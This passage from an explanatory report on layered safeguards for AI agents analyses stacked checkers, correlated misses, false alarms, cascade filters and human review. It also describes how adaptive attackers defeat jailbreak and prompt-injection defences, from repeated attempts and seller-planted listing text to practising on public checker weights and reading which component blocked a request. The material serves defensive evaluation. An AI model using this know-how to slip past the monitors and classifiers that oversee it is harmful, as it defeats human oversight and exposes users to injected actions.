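| Strongest defence alone | 65% |
| Requests on which each defence failed when attacked separately | 47% |
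| All six together, attacked directly | 57% |

Multiplying the six separate attack success rates would give about 14%, which is far too low, partly because Vicuna itself refuses some requests in every test and multiplication counts these refusals six times. Counting the requests on which every defence failed when attacked separately avoids this mistake and allows for correlation between the defences' failures, but the result was still 10 points too low. An attack on the whole stack can find prompts that separate attacks did not, and one defence can change the text that another checks. None of the four pairs of defences that Alotaibi and colleagues tested was safer than the better defence alone.

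Alotaibi and colleagues found, as Yang did, that stacking similar checks gives less protection than multiplying their error rates would suggest. Their results can't confirm that rules complement judges, because none of the seven defences they tested is a set of handwritten rules. They also had an attacker adapt to the defences, whereas Yang used a fixed set of cases. Their guard model let through 3% of attacks from one automated attacker but 19% from another, so a joint error rate measured against a single attacker or a fixed set of cases may not hold for the next attacker.

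### Checks that pass on only the doubtful cases

To save money, some systems send a case to the expensive checker only if a cheap one is unsure. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces GuardChain, a jailbreak detector that uses fixed text patterns, then a simple classifier based on word frequencies, and then a small neural network. Each of the three stages can block a prompt, allow it or pass it on.

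On familiar kinds of prompts, the errors of one word-based classifier and the neural network overlapped by 23%. Majhi and colleagues take this as evidence that the two complement each other. The overlap shows that each catches much of what the other gets wrong, but not that their error rates multiply, as they would if the errors were independent. If each erred on 5% of prompts, independent errors would overlap by at most 5%.

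The neural network can correct the classifier's mistakes only on the prompts it receives. On attacks from sources that the classifier had not met in training, the classifier confidently judged 72% to be harmless, so they never reached the neural network. For a design like this,

miss rate = share confidently allowed + share passed on × later stage's miss rate on those cases

Even a perfect final stage could not bring the miss rate below 72%. When every checker must approve each action, as in Yang's stacks, one checker's confident mistake does not prevent another from objecting. But the slowest and most expensive checker then has to examine every action.

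### False alarms

Each added checker can stop more harmful actions, but it can also stop more legitimate ones. If any checker can stop an action and their false alarms are independent,

combined false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *f*ₙ)

where *f*₁ to *f*ₙ are the separate false alarm rates. Five checkers that each stop 2% of legitimate actions would together stop 9.6%. Correlated false alarms reduce this total, so correlation is welcome here even though it is harmful for misses.

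In practice, stacked checks may miss the same attacks without sharing many false alarms. On 246 legitimate actions, Yang's rule layer and the DeepSeek judge each raised 17 false alarms, six of them on the same actions. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared about one. Because of this overlap, the pair stopped 28 legitimate actions instead of about 33. But each of the other four judges shared at most one false alarm with the rule layer, so nearly all the false alarms from any one of them would stop additional legitimate actions.

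Harmful actions are usually rare, so a checker with a low false-alarm rate can still stop many more legitimate actions than harmful ones. Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and each checker stops 2% of legitimate actions and misses 10% of harmful ones. The table gives average numbers for one checker and for several ways of using two, assuming the two checkers' false alarms are independent.

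| Arrangement | Legitimate actions stopped | Harmful actions stopped | Share of stopped actions that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 2,000 | 9.0 | 0.4% |
| Either of two can stop an action, misses independent | 3,960 | 9.9 | 0.2% |
| Either of two can stop an action, joint miss rate 5% | 3,960 | 9.5 | 0.2% |
| Both must object, misses independent | 40 | 8.1 | 17% |

If the misses are independent, the second checker stops about 2,200 extra legitimate actions for every extra harmful one. If 5% of harmful actions get past both checkers, close to what Yang found for Haiku and Opus, the figure is about 3,900. This could be worthwhile if each harmful action would delete a company's database and each false alarm causes a minute's delay, but not if the agent is making small purchases such as backpacks.

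Requiring both checkers to object nearly eliminates the false alarms but lets through about one more harmful action in ten. It also means that neither checker can veto an action alone, so an attacker needs to mislead only one of them. This arrangement is therefore better suited to accidental mistakes than to attacks.

Even the formula for combined false alarms can underestimate them when checks affect one another. Alotaibi and colleagues tested their seven defences on 100 harmless prompts. Vicuna refused 8 without any defences. When they tested each defence separately, at least one led to a refusal on 60 of the prompts. If the refusals had been independent, that figure would have been 81. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no single defence had refused. The priming prompt and the altered copies both change what Vicuna writes, and together they seem to have caused refusals that neither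 caused alone. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused 398.

A pure veto should not create new refusals in this way if each checker judges the same unchanged action. But if the agent can retry after a veto, the checkers will judge actions that their separate tests did not include, so only a test of the whole system can measure the result.

### Whether a request for review counts as a catch

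Some checkers can send an action to a person for review instead of allowing or stopping it. In Yang's test, GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions for review, while the rule layer and the other judges each sent between 2 and 17. If review counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed only 1.4% of harmful actions and was by far the most accurate checker. Its miss rate rises to 9.8%, about the same as the others, if review counts as a miss.

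The choice affected five of Yang's conclusions, and each time GPT-5.5 looked better when review counted as a catch.

| Question | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| How often does GPT-5.5 miss? | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| How strongly do its errors correlate with the other judges'? | Phi from 0.15 to 0.25 | Phi of at least 0.33 |
| How many layers is it worth with a Claude judge? | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
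| How many harmful actions does it add to the three Claude judges? | 21 | 13 |
| In how many of 12 comparisons do rules with a judge significantly beat two judges? | 6 | 12 |

The comparisons in the last row use only the largest of the three collections. In the cloud collection, rules with a judge won at most one of the 12 comparisons, because the rule layer missed so much there.

Neither way of counting is right for every system. If no person is available, an agent that waits for review has not done any harm, but it has not finished the task either, and one that proceeds without an answer has effectively ignored the checker. If a person does review the cases, the result depends on how many harmful actions that person stops. GPT-5.5 let 8 harmful actions through without asking for review, so

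miss rate = (8 + 47 × reviewer's miss rate) / 560

With a perfect reviewer, the miss rate is 1.4%. The testers in Anthropic's study of permission requests stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and a reviewer who did no better would leave the miss rate at 8.7%. A reviewer who sees only the cases a checker has flagged might be more attentive. But at base rates like those in the example of 100,000 actions, nearly all of those cases would be legitimate, and the testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as they answered more requests.

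## How robust a checker can be against an attacker who adapts

Yang's miss rates are averages over 560 harmful actions that nobody had designed to get past the checkers. A real attacker can keep looking until she finds an action that every checker misses.

### Why an average does not limit the attacker

Suppose a designer tests the shopping agent's checker on 1,000 harmful orders and it misses 10, all of them from listings that mention a product recall. The average miss rate is 1%. A seller who discovers this weakness will mention a recall in every listing, and the checker will then miss nearly all of her orders. The test measured

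average miss rate = sum, over kinds of attack, of (share of test cases × miss rate on that kind)

but the seller's success depends on the highest miss rate among the kinds of attack that she can find and that still achieve her goal. The shares in the test set don't matter to her.

A second checker that catches every recall listing in the test would bring the joint miss rate on these 1,000 orders to zero. But the test set is a tiny sample of what the seller could write. If the second checker also has a weakness, a single listing may get past both checkers, even though none in the test did.

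*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that defeated 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Four of the 12 were filters that screen text for attacks. Three let through more than 90% of the attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. Combining several filters did not solve the problem. Many of the successful attacks read like ordinary office notices, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also stop a lot of legitimate text.

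These results come from a threat model that favours the attacker. The automated attacker had plenty of computing power and could see each filter's confidence score, which a deployed product might hide. Nasr and colleagues allowed this because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

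The problem is older than language-model agents. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten methods for detecting altered images and found that many failed even when the attacker did not know which one was in use.

Stacks of safeguards have the same weakness. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline that completely stopped a standard attack, but an attack designed for that pipeline got 71% of harmful requests through. The pipeline used small open models, so stronger classifiers might do better, but its thresholds were strict enough to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which few products could tolerate. The layers still gave some protection, since the designed attack succeeded less often than the standard attack did on a model with no safeguards.

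### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, she has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 63% in 100 and 99% in 460. Reducing the chance per attempt to 0.1% only raises the number of attempts she needs for a 63% chance to about 1,000.

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some targets are harder than others. Given the success rate of a single attack on the unprotected computer-use agent built on Claude Opus 4.6, at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost certainly have succeeded, yet attackers failed in about a fifth of cases. However, attackers can also learn something from each refusal about what to change, which improves their chances. These figures are therefore a rough guide and may be too high or too low.

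### Limits, detection and suspension

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the checker, ten attempts give the attacker about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. The limit works only if she cannot open another account and start again.

Detection can do more, because a blocked attempt is also a warning. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *m*, and the provider suspends the account with probability *d* after each blocked attempt. If the attacker continues until she succeeds or loses the account, then

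chance of success before suspension = *m* / (*m* + (1 − *m*) × *d*)

The table uses *m* = 1%.

| Chance of suspension after each blocked attempt | Success with one account | Success with ten accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 9% | 62% |
| 50% | 2% | 18% |
| 100% | 1% | 10% |

Suspension helps most when new accounts are expensive or the provider can link accounts that belong to the same person. It also requires the provider to look at more than one request at a time. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) presents an automated attack that got past classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI but set off many flags. The paper recommends monitoring batches of requests as well as single ones.

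Counting flags could separate attackers from most ordinary users. If a checker flags one legitimate request in 2,000, a legitimate user who sends 1,000 requests will get half a flag on average, and ten flags would be extraordinarily unlikely by chance. But false alarms cluster among certain users. A toxicologist's questions may all look suspicious, so a rule that suspends accounts after ten flags would be much more likely to suspend her account than this calculation implies.

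None of this is easy to apply to the dishonest seller, because she does not need an account with the agent's provider. Her text reaches the checker through other people's accounts, and suspending those would punish her victims. The provider would instead have to notice that flags from many users trace back to one listing and block it. She also does not need to succeed against any particular user. If 10,000 agents read her listing and 1% of them order the rucksack, she makes 100 sales.

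She can also practise by buying the same agent, pointing it at her own listing and revising the text until it works, which puts only her own account at risk. If the checker's weights are public, she can practise on her own computer, where the provider cannot see any flags.

### Detecting an altered input is nearly as hard as reading it correctly

The attacker in Wu and colleagues' experiments could change each pixel of a product photograph by up to 16 steps. It is hard to build a captioner that describes the altered photographs correctly, but a designer might hope that it is much easier to build one that detects the alteration and refuses to answer.

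Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that it is only somewhat easier. A detector, in his sense, is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε on a photograph if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects anything:

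1. Run the detector on the photograph. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the photograph, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.

Suppose the attacker has moved the photograph by at most ε/2. The search must find an image, because the detector accepts the original, which is within ε/2 of the altered photograph. Any image the search finds is also within ε/2 of the altered photograph, so it is within ε of the original, where the detector's label must be correct. A detector that is robust to changes of 16 steps thus gives a classifier that is robust to changes of 8 steps and has at most the same error rate.

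Nobody could run this classifier in practice, because the search covers far too many images. Tramèr argues that its existence would still be surprising, because robust classifiers seem to be limited more by training data than by computing power. He used the theorem to check 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. One detector's claimed accuracy under attack was 75% at a certain distance, when the best classifier reached 30% at half that distance. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, so the claims are more likely to be mistaken than to be accidental breakthroughs.

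The proof applies only if distance is measured so that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, and if the attacker stays within a fixed distance of a harmless original. Small changes to pixels meet these conditions, but a planted sentence does not, because the seller can write anything and has no original to stay close to. The theorem is therefore only an analogy for text filters, and the experiments by Nasr and colleagues are better evidence.

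### A filter that is weaker than the model

To save money, a provider may screen prompts with a model much smaller than the one it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that no general method for building such a filter works for every model.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool for delaying when a message can be read. The sender can lock the message quickly, but opening it takes a set amount of computation, which extra computers cannot speed up. If a prompt hides a harmful request this way, a powerful model has time to open the request and carry it out. A filter that runs for much less time cannot open it or distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

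The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the filter runs significantly faster than the model and has no access to the model's internal workings, and that innocent prompts are varied enough for an attacker's prompt to be disguised as one of them.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof is contrived, because they designed it to look for locked requests and carry them out. They showed that no fast filter can protect some models, but they did not show that any product in use is one of those models. They argue that weaknesses in cryptography that looked artificial have often foreshadowed real attacks. That is a reason for caution, but it isn't enough to estimate how often a real filter would fail.

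They also prove a limit on filters that read the model's answer. For any model, they can construct another model and a definition of harm such that no efficient filter can separate harmful answers from harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This result requires harm that is hard to recognise, and they note that an output filter is trivial to build when recognising harm is easy.

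### What the two theorems leave open

Many harmful actions are easy to recognise. However well the seller hides her instruction, the price has to appear in the call, where a monitor can compare it with the user's 60-dollar limit. Tramèr's theorem doesn't rule out this check, because classifying a price as above or below 60 dollars is already easy. Dongol's fence theorem also holds regardless of what text the model follows.

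The difficulty returns when the rule depends on something code cannot read directly. To enforce "red", a checker has to interpret a photograph that the seller may have altered, and Tramèr's result makes it unlikely that the checker can simply detect the alteration. For the plumber's bill, the checker lacks a trustworthy account number, and neither more computing power nor a better detector would supply one.

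Ball and colleagues' result on prompts also does not rule out a filter about as powerful as the model, although the designer then needs a reason to trust the filter. The result does not cover checkers that read the model's internal activity, which some deployed systems now use.

### How much effort deployed classifiers demand

The best public evidence about deployed checkers concerns misuse, where the attacker is a user seeking dangerous information. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's original system, in which one classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the model's answer. Both are trained on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a document that defines permitted and forbidden content.

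In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested later versions. They found that some answers look harmless without the prompt, so they replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together. To save compute, they then added a first-stage classifier that needs less of it and sent only suspicious exchanges to the second stage. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reads the protected model's internal activity. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the final score for those exchanges combines the results of both stages.

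Paid red-teamers tried to get each version to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer at least six of them in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
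| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The final version has the lowest rate, but the vulnerability counts are small. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The reduction in computing power is much clearer, because the final version needs only 3.5% as much as the first.

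The time needed to find a working attack is more informative than the count of one success in 198,000 attempts. That count is not a miss rate, because the attempts include all the failures on the way to a working attack, and an attacker who has found one can use it again. The only high-risk vulnerability in the final version took 30 hours to find, and in about 1,700 hours nobody found an attack that got all eight questions answered in the required detail.

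More skilled attackers did better. Nobody in the paid programme found an attack on the probe-free two-stage version that got all eight questions answered, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that the strongest attack it tested, which had taken months to develop, got 92% to 100% of harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* notes that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with smaller budgets.

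The UK's AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across many harmful requests, in every system it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two systems released six months apart. An expert broke the older system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack, but needed over seven hours to develop a new attack that worked on the newer system. More recently, the institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

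Having to spend seven hours on an attack will not stop a determined expert, but it would stop many casual attackers, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer. The 10-minute result shows how quickly this protection can disappear. Once somebody publishes an attack, others can copy it without repeating the work, so the developer has to find and fix the weakness before the attack spreads.

Strong protection in one area also doesn't imply strong protection in another. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team reports that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. He attributes improvements in robustness to targeted investment by companies, not to more capable models. AISI's data support this, since general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

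A designer cannot use these hours to estimate how long the shopping agent's checker would withstand attack. A misuse classifier looks for a few dangerous subjects that rarely come up in ordinary conversation, while the shopping agent's checker has to separate good orders from bad ones when both involve backpacks. A developer may also have spent much less on the shopping agent's checker.

### What a claim of robustness must state

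A developer who calls a checker robust should state what the attackers knew. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of every defence, since a real attacker may learn them. The developer should also state who or what carried out the attacks, because in Nasr and colleagues' comparison on selected cases, people collectively succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69%.

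A test report should state how many attempts the attackers made, because a success rate of 1% could be the chance that a single attempt succeeds or the chance that at least one of 1,000 does. It should also state the hours the attackers worked, any limits on attempts, and the rule for suspending accounts. If the testers were exempt from suspension, the result may understate the deployed system's protection.

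An attacker's access includes what they can change and what they can observe. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, the attacker succeeded 71% of the time when they could see which component had blocked each request. An attack prepared without any access to the pipeline still succeeded 33% of the time. McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike, which would hide some of this information from the attacker but would not stop attacks prepared without access to the pipeline.

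The claim also has to define the harm. An attacker who gets past a checker may gain little, because the disguise that fools it may also confuse the model. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two earlier attacks, which reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74%, one to 32% and the other to 49%. The strongest attack on the newer classifiers reduced the models' capability by less than 5%, so a high evasion rate there is much more worrying. For an agent, the claim should likewise distinguish between an attacker getting the action she wanted and getting only some unintended action.

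All of this should be reported with the checker's false alarm rate. A usable claim about the shopping agent might be that testers spent 200 hours making 5,000 attempts with their own listings, and that in 12 of those attempts the agent bought an item the user had not asked for. The claim would also state that the testers had read the checker's instructions and could see its verdicts but not its scores, and that the checker stopped 3% of legitimate orders at the same settings. A designer could tell from this that the test does not cover a seller who has the checker's weights, and that a seller who finds one of the 12 successful listings could use it against every customer.
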